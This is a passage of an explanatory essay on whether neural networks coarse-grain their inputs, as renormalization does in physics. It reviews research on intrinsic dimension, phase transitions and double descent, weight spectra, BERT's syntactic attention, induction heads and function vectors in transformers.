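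Related words in a text are often far apart, as when a pronoun in the tenth paragraph refers to a name in the first. Attention lets a transformer connect such words in a single layer, without first merging everything between them into larger blocks. So there is no reason to expect its successive layers to correspond to longer and longer stretches of text, the way the layers of Mehta and Schwab's network corresponded to larger and larger patches of spins.

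Small details do not reliably matter less at larger scales either. If a telephone number appears early in a document and again later, the model has to reproduce every digit. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. The spelling "theatre" in the first line makes "colour" more likely than "color" in the last.

The shape of a transformer is a more obvious obstacle. De Mello Koch and colleagues thought it almost certain that deep learning involves some coarse-graining, because the networks they had in mind have more input units than output units. A transformer uses equally many numbers for each token in every layer, so any coarse-graining would have to happen without the layers narrowing. Rajpal and Goodman's recurrent networks did compress their states as they learned, but their design included a narrow layer.

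### Counting the dimensions that a layer uses

A layer can have thousands of activations and still use only a small part of the space they make available. Points along a coiled wire have three coordinates each, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any of them, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1. One can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points from how the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a typical point roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by eight in a solid. In a network, each point is the set of activations that one input produces in a given layer.

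If the layers of a transformer worked like renormalization steps, the intrinsic dimension of its activations should fall from layer to layer. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found that in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images, the dimension instead rose in the first layers, fell sharply in the middle, and then stayed level or rose a little again. The activations best reflected the meaning of the inputs after the first peak, where the dimension had dropped.

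Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a high-dimensional abstraction phase in language transformers*, studied five language models and also found a peak, but they located the abstraction at the peak itself. Activations there were the first to fully capture the linguistic content of the input and the first to work well as a starting point for other language tasks. They could also be used to predict the activations of other language models. Models whose peak began earlier were better at predicting the next token.

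Valeriani and colleagues therefore connect abstraction with the part of the curve that has fewer dimensions, while Cheng and colleagues connect it with the part that has more. The two studies used different kinds of data and different tests of abstraction, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Both found that the dimension increases first, which does not happen when one coarse-grains a magnet by removing some of its spins.

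Attention is a plausible cause of the increase. A token's first vector depends only on the token and its position. Attention then adds information from the rest of the text, and describing a word in its context takes more numbers than describing the word alone. If this explanation is right, the early layers gather information, and any coarse-graining must happen at the same time or later.

A layer can have a high intrinsic dimension and still contain compact variables, because the dimension reflects everything that varies between inputs, including topic, grammar, tone and position in the sentence. Each of these could have a small internal variable, and the total would still be large. A low dimension does not show that any variable is useful, since a layer that mapped every text to the same point would have dimension zero and could not predict anything. The coarse-graining criterion concerns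 the variables behind a particular ability, and the dimension of a whole layer does not isolate them.

### A test for transformers

For Boltzmann machines, the analogy with renormalization has produced an algebraic identity and a few exact cases constructed for the purpose. For transformers, the analogy is only procedural, since renormalization and transformers both transform a description many times. Still, it suggests the testable claim that most differences between inputs are irrelevant and shrink from layer to layer, while a few are relevant and grow.

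One could test this by making many small changes to a passage, such as substituting a synonym, changing a name, or adding a comma or a "not", and measuring how far each change moves the last token's activations in every layer. One would divide each distance by the typical distance between unrelated passages in the same layer, because the overall size of the activations can change with depth. If the layers acted like renormalization steps, the effect of most changes should shrink steadily with depth, and the few that persist should be the ones that alter the model's prediction.

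The result could easily be negative. The layers of a transformer have different weights, so a difference that shrinks in one layer may not keep shrinking in the next. In the Ising chain, we can speak of fixed points only because the same rule applies at every step.

A positive result would identify the details that a network discards, which would be evidence that it coarse-grains its input. The coarse-graining criterion also requires identifying the variables that the remaining differences act through, which this result would not do. One would also have to run the same measurements on the network before training, since differences between inputs might shrink even in layers with random weights.

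## Jumps in performance and changes in internal organization

Wei and colleagues compared emergent abilities to phase transitions, the abrupt changes that occur when water boils or a magnet cools. A benchmark curve meets few of the requirements for a phase transition in physics, but researchers have also reported sudden changes inside networks, where the comparison is more likely to hold.

### What physicists require

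A control parameter is a quantity that an experimenter can vary, such as temperature. An order parameter is a large-scale quantity, calculated from the parts of the system, that shows which phase the system is in. A magnet's order parameter is its magnetisation, the average of all its spins. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* sets out the textbook classification of phase transitions. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition, as density does when water boils, and grows smoothly from zero in a continuous transition.

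A simple model of a magnet, in which every spin responds to the average $m$ of all the others, has a continuous transition. If $T$ is the temperature divided by the critical temperature, $m$ has to satisfy

$$m = \tanh(m/T).$$

At $T = 1$ and above, the only solution is $m = 0$. Below that, two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, with these sizes:

| $T$ | Size of $m$ |
|---|---|
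| 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |

The magnetisation changes continuously, but just below the critical temperature it is roughly $\sqrt{3(1-T)}$, so at 1% below that temperature it is 17% of its maximum. The power in such a law, here 1/2, is called a critical exponent.

The transition also breaks the symmetry between up and down, because a cold magnet ends up in one of the two solutions. Physicists often tell phases apart by their symmetries, although boiling is an exception because a liquid and its vapour have the same symmetry.

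Strictly speaking, a phase transition also requires an infinitely large system. In a finite magnet, every average is a ratio of finite sums of smooth functions of temperature, so it changes smoothly. The curve can have a corner or jump only in the limit of infinitely many spins. In practice, physicists compare samples of increasing size and check that the change sharpens around the same temperature.

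### Benchmark scores as phase transitions

Krakauer and colleagues' objection that "scale" is not a single quantity like temperature is weaker than it looks, because temperature also summarises the motion of a huge number of particles. A summary works as a control parameter if systems with the same value behave alike. The number of weights does not meet this condition, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on tasks where the much larger GPT-3 did not. Training loss is a better control parameter, but models with similar loss can still differ in ability.

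Using the number of weights raises a further problem. A physicist can add spins to a magnet while holding its temperature fixed. On a scaling plot, the size of the system is already the horizontal axis, so researchers cannot increase it separately to check whether the jump becomes sharper.

When a benchmark score is the order parameter, the same outputs can produce a jump under exact-match scoring and a smooth rise under partial credit. Whether a quantity measured inside the network jumps can also depend on the data. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) examines linear models that learn to generate data resembling their training examples, using an order parameter that measures how much of the data's hidden structure a model has recovered. On idealised data, where variation spreads almost evenly over all directions, this quantity jumped once there were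 enough examples. On photographs of faces, it was large after only a few examples and then rose smoothly.

The smooth rise was misleading because most of the variation in real images lies along a few directions, and the models matched in that general pattern, not in the structure specific to the data. The same paper proposes a refined order parameter that suits real images and again shows a sharp transition. The refinement is justified independently of the jump because it is meant to measure recovery of the hidden structure. Without such a justification, a researcher could keep trying order parameters until one jumped.

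Wei and colleagues do not name a symmetry that a model breaks when it learns to add. This is the least serious gap in the comparison with phase transitions, since boiling breaks no symmetry either. The comparison looks more promising near the critical size, where Zhao and colleagues found a split between training runs that clearly succeeded and runs that clearly failed. Small physical systems near a first-order transition are likewise rarely between phases.

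Even a real phase transition in a benchmark score would not meet the coarse-graining criterion, because the score summarises a model's answers rather than its internal components. When a magnet cools, by contrast, the order parameter summarises the spins and is itself the new effective variable.

### Double descent and linear regression

Double descent, a curve from machine learning, does behave like a phase transition in the physicists' sense. In the traditional account, a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in its data and one with too many fits the noise, so the error on new data should fall and then rise as models grow. In double descent, the error then falls again. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit every training example exactly.

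Krakauer and colleagues reject the curve as evidence of emergence because linear and polynomial regression also produce it. They attribute it to how researchers measure or penalise a model's complexity on either side of the threshold, and to how well the training examples cover the ways the test data vary.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, worked out the linear case in detail. A "teacher" multiplies $d$ random inputs by $d$ fixed weights, adds them up and adds noise with variance $D$. A "student" of the same form tries to learn the weights from $N$ examples. When $d$ and $N$ are both very large, the student's final error depends on them only through the ratio $\alpha = d/N$, the number of weights per example. If the student's weights start at zero and $r$ is the average square of the teacher's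 weights, the error on new data is

$$\frac{D}{1-\alpha}\ \text{ for } \alpha<1, \qquad r\,\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha} + D\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ \text{ for } \alpha>1.$$

With $D = r = 1$, the formulas give:

| Weights per example | Error on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 101 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
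| 10 | 0 | 2.01 |

Just below the threshold, the student uses nearly all its degrees of freedom to fit the training examples, including their noise, which forces some weights to extreme values. Above the threshold, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and training that starts with all weights at zero finds the set with the smallest norm. Adding weights then spreads the effect of the noise more thinly across them. The first of the two descents is missing here because the student and teacher have the same form, so a small student is never too simple for its task.

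The second descent in this example is a recovery from a very high error and reflects no new skill. As $\alpha$ grows, the error approaches 2, which is also the error of a student that always outputs zero. Nothing in the table suggests that the large student has organised its knowledge better.

Yet Li and Goldenfeld call the same curve a phase transition and describe the large student's behaviour as emergent. They have a good case, since the ratio $\alpha$ is a control parameter, which they hold fixed while taking the limit of infinite size. Near the threshold, the error grows in proportion to $1/|1-\alpha|$, which gives a critical exponent of 1, and training takes longer and longer to settle, as a magnet does near its critical temperature.

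They also found that, below the threshold, the trained student's final weights do not depend on its starting weights. Above it, $N$ examples can fix only $N$ of the $d$ independent directions in which the weights can vary, so a fraction $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the directions keep their starting values however long training lasts. With two weights per example, that fraction is half. Li and Goldenfeld compare this lasting dependence on the starting weights to the current in a superconductor, which continues to flow after the voltage is removed, and they show that the two response functions have the same mathematical form.

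Krakauer and colleagues' argument therefore needs revision, because it assumes that nothing emerges in linear regression. Goldenfeld, whose work on cellular automata they cite when they define emergence, disagrees. Their conclusion can still be defended in another way. Li and Goldenfeld's effective theory describes the training process. It replaces the $d$ weights with one representative weight and predicts the error from $\alpha$, the noise and the size of the true weights. The student model doesn't calculate any of these quantities to answer a question. Double descent can thus be emergent as a fact about learning without being evidence of new internal variables behind an ability.

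In deep networks, double descent may involve more than this. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can describe the curve rigorously for linear regression and a few related models, but there is no complete theory yet. A 2023 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found an internal change around the peak in very small networks that compress many features into a narrow hidden layer. The networks used that layer to represent individual examples when they had few training examples, and features that recur across examples when they had many. In between, they did neither well, and the error on new data rose. So the same curve can appear with or without a change in what the network represents, and distinguishing the two cases requires measurements inside the network.

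### Guth and Ménard's weight spectra

Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by a measurement of this kind, Guth and Ménard's finding that the spectrum of a convolutional network's weights changes from exponential to scale-free at the double-descent peak.

The weights leading into a layer's units vary from unit to unit. A spectrum here lists the variances of these weights along independent directions, from largest to smallest. In an exponential spectrum, the variance at rank $k$ is proportional to $e^{-k/c}$. If $c$ is 30, the variance falls to 37% of its previous value every 30 ranks, so a few dozen directions account for most of the total. In a scale-free spectrum, the variance is proportional to $k^{-a}$. Doubling the rank always cuts the variance by the same factor, and there is no typical number of directions beyond which little variance remains.

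Guth and Ménard's published papers support the exponential part of this picture. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), they and two colleagues found that weight spectra consist of an exponential part and a tail that looks like random noise. In a layer 128 units wide, only about 30 dimensions were informative, and this number grew with network width but levelled off. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), Guth and Ménard compared networks trained on different collections of natural images and found that, in a range of layers, the directions themselves seem to be the same. The spectra therefore probably reflect something the networks have learned rather than an accident of one training run.

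The change at the peak has weaker support. Krakauer and colleagues cited it briefly as work in preparation, without giving numbers or specifying the convolutional network or the task. Related theory makes a link to performance plausible. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) connects power-law tails in the weights of two simple kinds of network with how well those networks handle new data. But these networks are much simpler than the ones Guth and Ménard study.

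Scale-free spectra are also common in the data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs, the variance falls almost exactly as a power law between ranks 11 and 200. The exponent is −1.35, so doubling the rank cuts the variance by about 61%. A network whose features become scale-free may just be passing on more of the statistics of its input. This would not explain why the change happens at the peak, because the input is the same on both sides, but a larger network might have room for more of the input's directions.

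McKenzie's *Emergence* counts being scale-free as an emergent property of some physical systems. But the change from an exponential to a scale-free spectrum seems to be the opposite of what the coarse-graining criterion requires. An exponential spectrum has a natural cut-off, so the layer can be described compactly with about 30 directions, whereas a scale-free spectrum has no such cut-off. The larger network may be better organised, but its spectrum alone gives no reason to think that it uses fewer variables.

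Guth and Ménard's result answers only the last of the five questions for a claimed case, by showing that the scale-free spectrum was absent in smaller networks. The spectrum describes the whole layer and does not vary with the input, so it can't be used to predict which images the network will label correctly. Krakauer and colleagues also don't mention an intervention. The spectrum and the error change at the same network size, and size could be the cause of both. One could test this by removing the lower-ranked directions from a large trained network until its spectrum has a cut-off like a small network's. If accuracy on new images hardly changed, the new part of the spectrum would not be the cause of the improvement.

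### A small transformer learning to spell

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* follows a change during training in a model of fixed size. Noah and Tao Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, one character at a time. They trained it from five random starting points, for 600 epochs each. At each checkpoint they had the model write 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

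Several measurements changed together around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5. The variety of misspelled words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. The model went from writing "y" and "yo" to writing "you". However, the training and validation losses fell smoothly throughout.

The paper's main order parameter is the index of dispersion. The Hongs split the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. The index is near 1 when events are rare and independent, and lower when they are more regular. The index for correct words fell from near 1 to below 1, while the index for incorrect words rose from below 1 to near 1. The Hongs interpret this reversal as the appearance of hidden order.

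Most of the reversal has a simpler explanation. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so the index is $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. A model that gets 10% of its words right would score 0.9 for correct words and 0.1 for incorrect ones, while one that gets 80% right would score 0.2 and 0.8. The order of the two indices reverses because the model spells better, without any change in how the words are arranged.

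The timing needs a separate explanation, which may be the way the model wrote its text. By default, the Hongs had it always choose the most probable next character. Suppose that after "yo" the model gives "u" a probability of 0.45 and a space 0.46. It will write "yo" every time. If a little more training moves these to 0.47 and 0.45, it will write "you" every time, while the loss on that character falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. A smooth improvement in the probabilities therefore produces a sudden change in the text. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in multiple-choice grades, and it would also explain why the loss looks smooth.

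The Hongs take the temporary surge of misspellings as a sign that the model has to cross a barrier between two states, as in a first-order transition. But the surge could also occur because the model begins to attempt longer words, which it can misspell in more ways.

The Hongs present their statistics as internal measures that answer Schaeffer and colleagues' critique. But they compute all of them from the text the model writes, and they acknowledge that the connection to changes inside the network remains an open question. They answer none of the five questions, since they identified no internal variable to intervene on. They also tested only one model size and left for future work the comparison of sizes that could reveal a real phase transition.

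### Attention to grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues' *Sudden drops in the loss* (2023) is the other study that Krakauer and colleagues find persuasive, and it comes much closer to showing a cause. It concerns models of the same type as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. In a trained model, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head might connect verbs to their objects, so that in "the dog chased the old cat" it links "chased" to "cat". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

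Measurements throughout training showed that the structure formed within a brief window, during which the loss also dropped steeply. Because the loss is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the drop. The models became good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only after the structure had formed.

This order of events suggests but does not establish that the structure causes the grammatical ability, since some other change could have produced the structure first and the ability later. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that discouraged heads from attending to grammatically related words. Models trained this way did not develop the normal grammatical abilities, which is good evidence that the structure is necessary for those abilities.

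They also found that briefly suppressing the structure and then letting it form produced a better model than normal training did. They concluded that the structure competes with other useful things the model can learn. So a structure can be necessary for one ability and still make the model worse overall if it forms too early. The steep drop in the loss is a poor guide to how much the change helps in the long run.

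Penalising attention to "keys" and "cabinet" may deprive the model of information as well as structure, because it needs information from those words to decide which is the verb's subject, however it represents grammar. A more precise intervention would leave a trained model's weights unchanged, redirect one head from the true subject to another noun, and check whether the model now makes the verb agree with the wrong noun. That would test whether the head's choice of word determines agreement, as the bracket example tested depth.

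In Chen and colleagues' case, the structure was clearly absent earlier, and changing it changes the behaviour, though with qualifications. The evidence for compactness is suggestive. Krakauer and colleagues say the structure seems to support a simpler description, and they compare it to a flock, in which many birds move in a few collective ways. A description that records only which word depends on which would be far smaller than the full set of attention weights.

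Nobody yet knows how much of the model's behaviour that description would predict. If the description screened off the finer detail, the model would judge two sentences with the same grammatical links equally grammatical, whatever words they contained. A model that accepts "the keys to the cabinet are here" but is less likely to accept "the yaks near the turbine are here" would be relying on something besides the links, perhaps on how often the words appeared together in its training data.

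Krakauer and colleagues present Chen and colleagues' study as a candidate for emergence through scaling, comparing larger networks and more data to more birds in a flock. But Chen and colleagues observed the change during training, not as the model grew. They found that a new structure can form suddenly and support an ability. Testing whether such a structure also explains why a larger model can do what a smaller one can't would require the same measurements on fully trained models of several sizes.

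## Induction heads and the onset of in-context learning

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. An induction head is an attention head that makes a model expect a sequence to continue as it did earlier in the same text. They proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Few-shot tests depend on in-context learning, so the proposal would connect many reported emergent abilities to a mechanism simple enough to describe explicitly.

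### Match and copy

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C D A and has to predict the next one. B followed A earlier, so B is a good guess. In small transformers, two heads in different layers produce this guess together.

The one in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, the kind of head whose time of formation *The Kinetics of Training* predicted. From each position it attends to the position before, and adds the identity of the token there to the current position's vector. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

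| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Does the record match the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | D | C | no |
| 5 (current) | A | D | no |

An attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can attend to, and gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. In the induction head, which sits in a later layer, the query carries the current token and the keys carry the recorded previous tokens, so position 2 gets the most weight. The head copies the token at that position, B, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

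A single layer can't do this because, without an earlier head, the key at position 2 depends only on B and has no information about the A before it. A one-layer model could still attend to the earlier A, but copying from there would produce another A.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice, and a head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of common phrases doesn't help. The head applies one procedure to any pair of tokens, whereas a table of every possible pair would need about 4.3 billion entries, since the models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

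Different circuits can implement the same induction rule. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work by position. A head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes that position to it. The induction head then attends to the token after that position.

### A change early in training

The 34 models included small ones with one to six layers. Some of these had only attention heads, and the rest also had multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. Another series of ordinary transformers ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

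The team measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. If a model uses what it has read, later tokens should be easier to predict. Early in training the gap was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 over a short window and stayed there. Because the loss is a logarithm, a gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. A gap of 0.15 means 1.16 times as much.

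In-context learning emerged between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. For the small models, the paper elsewhere gives 1 to 3 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there, the only place where the loss began to fall faster rather than more slowly. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

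Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would barely change such a curve. A visible bump means that many predictions changed at once. All-or-nothing grading can't explain the bump, just as it can't explain the drop in BERT's loss.

In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens. After the change, it predicted the last of these much better because the name had already appeared. But it got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley", a pattern that an induction head would wrongly repeat.

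The in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model as for the one with 13 billion weights. Large models predict better everywhere, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens and then improve about as much as small models do. Removing heads other than induction heads often raised the score, probably because the damage to ordinary prediction left more room for the context to help.

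### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

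The strongest causal evidence comes from ablation, or running a trained model with a head removed. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because some in-context learning could come from attention and MLPs acting together. The team did not ablate heads in the large models. The compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

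They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could contain an induction head. Each head received a trainable number $g$ between 0 and 1, and the key at position $j$ became a mixture of its own key and its neighbour's:

$$k'_j = g\,k_j + (1-g)\,k_{j-1}.$$

With $g$ near 0, the key at position 2 in the example reflects the A before it, so no earlier head is needed. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

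*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, notes that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point, not that the head's formation gave rise to the ability. Altering the keys tests formation directly, but it also makes other calculations based on the previous token easier, so the result doesn't completely single out match-and-copy.

For large models, the case rests mainly on timing, which is weaker evidence there because the team had only about 15 saved copies of each model. A common cause is also possible. The window might be when a network learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful structures. All the models also saw the same text in the same order, except in the runs on a different dataset, where the same change still occurred.

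Some heads in the 13-billion-weight model did more than literal copying. One that passed the test on random tokens also attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lists that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, with each pair followed by a number for its combination of categories. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, so it could match "June lion" with "March fish". Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads follow the same rule with looser matching: they find something similar to the current token earlier in the text and predict something similar to what followed it. These examples make the hypothesis plausible but don't show how much in-context learning works this way.

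### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task that required in-context learning. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to predict its label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could not solve the task by memorising them. For a while it guessed between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

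Researchers used clamping, which holds chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training, to supply parts of the induction circuit and watch the network learn the rest. They identified three interacting parts: recording the previous token, matching the current token to those records, and copying the label to the output. The learning curve was smooth when the network had to learn only copying, and nearly smooth when it had to learn only matching. The abrupt change appeared when the parts had to develop together.

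A toy calculation of theirs explains why. Suppose three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ must have a product of 1, and training reduces the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The number $a$ then changes at the rate

$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times faster. Improving one part helps little while the others are poor, so progress is slow at first and then accelerates without any outside trigger.

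The decomposition also helped to predict when the jump would happen. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump. But the network was tiny and the task artificial, and Singh and colleagues say only that the interaction of the three parts may explain the jump.

A simpler solution can cause delay as well. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, used sequences from systems like the four-state table described earlier, mostly with two or three states. Every sequence came from a new table of probabilities, which the model had to infer from the sequence itself. With $k$ states and all tables equally likely, the best estimate of the chance that state $i$ leads to state $j$ is

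$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ so far and $N_i$ is the number of times anything has. If there are two states, and state 1 has led to state 2 six times out of eight, the estimate is 7/10.

The transformers reached this solution in stages. They began by giving all states equal probability, then predicted each state according to how common it was in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quickly to counting what had followed the current state. Heads in their second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and Edelman and colleagues call them statistical induction heads. A one-layer transformer never made the switch. The models learned much faster on sequences in which the overall frequencies carried no information, which suggests that relying on those frequencies had slowed their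 learning.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training never leaves a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for how an induction head emerges. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length. Like Li and Goldenfeld's result for linear regression, this is an effective theory of training, not of how the network makes a prediction.

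*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads appeared abruptly in a language model, although the training examples that most influenced them were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from early, middle or late training worked equally well when the researchers moved them into the critical window. Induction heads still developed when 95% of the examples in that window were masked. The sharp onset therefore doesn't seem to depend on special text arriving at the right moment.

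### Function vectors and few-shot tasks

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean both a loss that falls along a text and success on a few-shot test, but these are different. In the few-shot prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the answer, "small", doesn't appear, so no head can copy it from there. The model has to work out that the task is to give opposites.

Other heads seem to carry that information. Todd and colleagues (2024) found that a vector taken from a model's activations during such a prompt can make the model perform the same task in other contexts. For example, the model may produce antonyms when an antonym vector is added to a prompt without antonym examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers look for heads whose outputs consistently affect the answer across many tasks, combine those outputs into a function vector,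 and add it to the activations for a prompt with no examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that they found, across twelve models, that function-vector heads affect few-shot performance more, especially at larger scales. This is evidence against extending the 2022 hypothesis to few-shot tasks in large models. It does not contradict the result for small attention-only models, because that result concerns how loss falls over the course of a text.

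The 2026 paper also complicates the function-vector account. In three Pythia models, it tested heads that respond to the labels in the examples and found that some of these heads push the model away from the correct answer. Adding up the outputs of all the heads that respond to a task can therefore hide opposing contributions.

Induction heads and function-vector heads may still be related in how they work or develop. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which studies models that gain layers during training, reports that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which the prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum. The researchers found heads arranged much like an induction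 circuit, except that they pass on the operation "add one" instead of a token. Each head supplies a different piece of the operation. Similar experiments on two Llama models and a Mistral model gave promising evidence of the same mechanism.

### Whether emergent abilities are just in-context learning

Lu and colleagues argued that many emergent abilities are not new abilities. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, larger models make better use of examples in a prompt, and instruction tuning makes them better at following instructions. Both improvements are predictable, so a benchmark jump would need no further explanation.

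The claim is still disputed. Berti et al. and Havlík raised the objections described earlier, and Krakauer et al. report the claim without taking a side.

GPT-3's addition scores only partly support the idea that induction heads explain its few-shot arithmetic. Examples more than doubled the largest model's accuracy on three-digit sums, but it already got a third of them right without examples or instruction tuning. The answer to a sum such as 348 + 571 is also unlikely to appear among the solved examples, so literal copying could supply the format of the answer but probably not its digits.

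Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the benchmarks, the formation of induction heads probably doesn't explain the jumps. The heads do appear abruptly and bring in-context learning with them, but they formed in every multi-layer model that Olsson and colleagues examined, including one with 13 million weights, and the in-context learning score was roughly constant from that size to 13 billion. The jump in addition happened among GPT-3 models with billions of weights, and the models on both sides of it presumably had induction heads.

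Function-vector heads are a better candidate, because their importance for few-shot tasks seems to grow with scale. Larger models may also match more abstract features, as the heads for translation and categories did. Either change could be gradual, and a gradual change would explain a jump only if the scoring method also contributed to it.

If the abilities reduced to in-context learning, we would still need to ask whether in-context learning itself meets the coarse-graining criterion. If it relies on new internal variables that screen off finer detail, the abilities built on it do too.

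### Induction heads and the coarse-graining criterion

Krakauer and colleagues do not discuss induction heads in their preprint. Applying their criterion here leads to different conclusions about continuing a repeated sequence and about in-context learning in general.

The narrow ability has a compact variable, the earlier position that an induction head has to select. This is the position after the previous occurrence of the current token. In a text of 500 tokens, specifying one of the 499 possible positions takes about 9 bits. Each layer of the small models represents the same text with 384,000 numbers. The variable predicts errors as well as successes, as in the case of "Mrs Potter".

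Induction heads are new structure that appears during training. They are absent early on, and one-layer models never form them. The architecture provides attention, but nobody specified that one head should record previous tokens and another should search those records. Among models with two or more layers, the presence of induction heads doesn't distinguish large models from small ones, so they are emergent over the course of training but not with scale.

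Interventions support a causal role for induction heads, although removing a whole head is a crude test. In the sequence A B C D A, a finer test would erase the record at position 2 that the previous token was A, and write that record at position 4. If the head works as described, the model should then predict D rather than B.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a more specific intervention, on abstract rules. The researchers tested Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, on ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB, in which it repeats the second. They took one function vector per rule from prompts with ten examples and added it to prompts with none. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB, while random vectors of the same size left it at 0.5%. Removing the heads that read out the answer cut the gains to 13% and 29%, so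 the vector carries the rule but needs other parts of the network to apply it. Because the researchers multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, the experiment is better evidence that the vector can control the answer than that the model normally relies on it to that degree.

The two verdicts differ on screening off. The description "match and copy" does make some detail unnecessary, because it holds for any tokens and for more than one kind of wiring, and it doesn't depend on a particular head. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head, accuracy stayed at around 98% because the weaker heads compensated. The strongest head on its own also reached about 98%.

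In the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, a simple rule nearly replaces the finer description. A sequence of 100 symbols with two possible states has about $10^{30}$ possible forms, yet two counts, the number of times each state has followed the current one, are nearly a sufficient statistic for predicting the next symbol. The trained transformers came close to the best possible predictions. As they switched to counting, their predictions moved away from those of their earlier strategy, so counting replaced that strategy.

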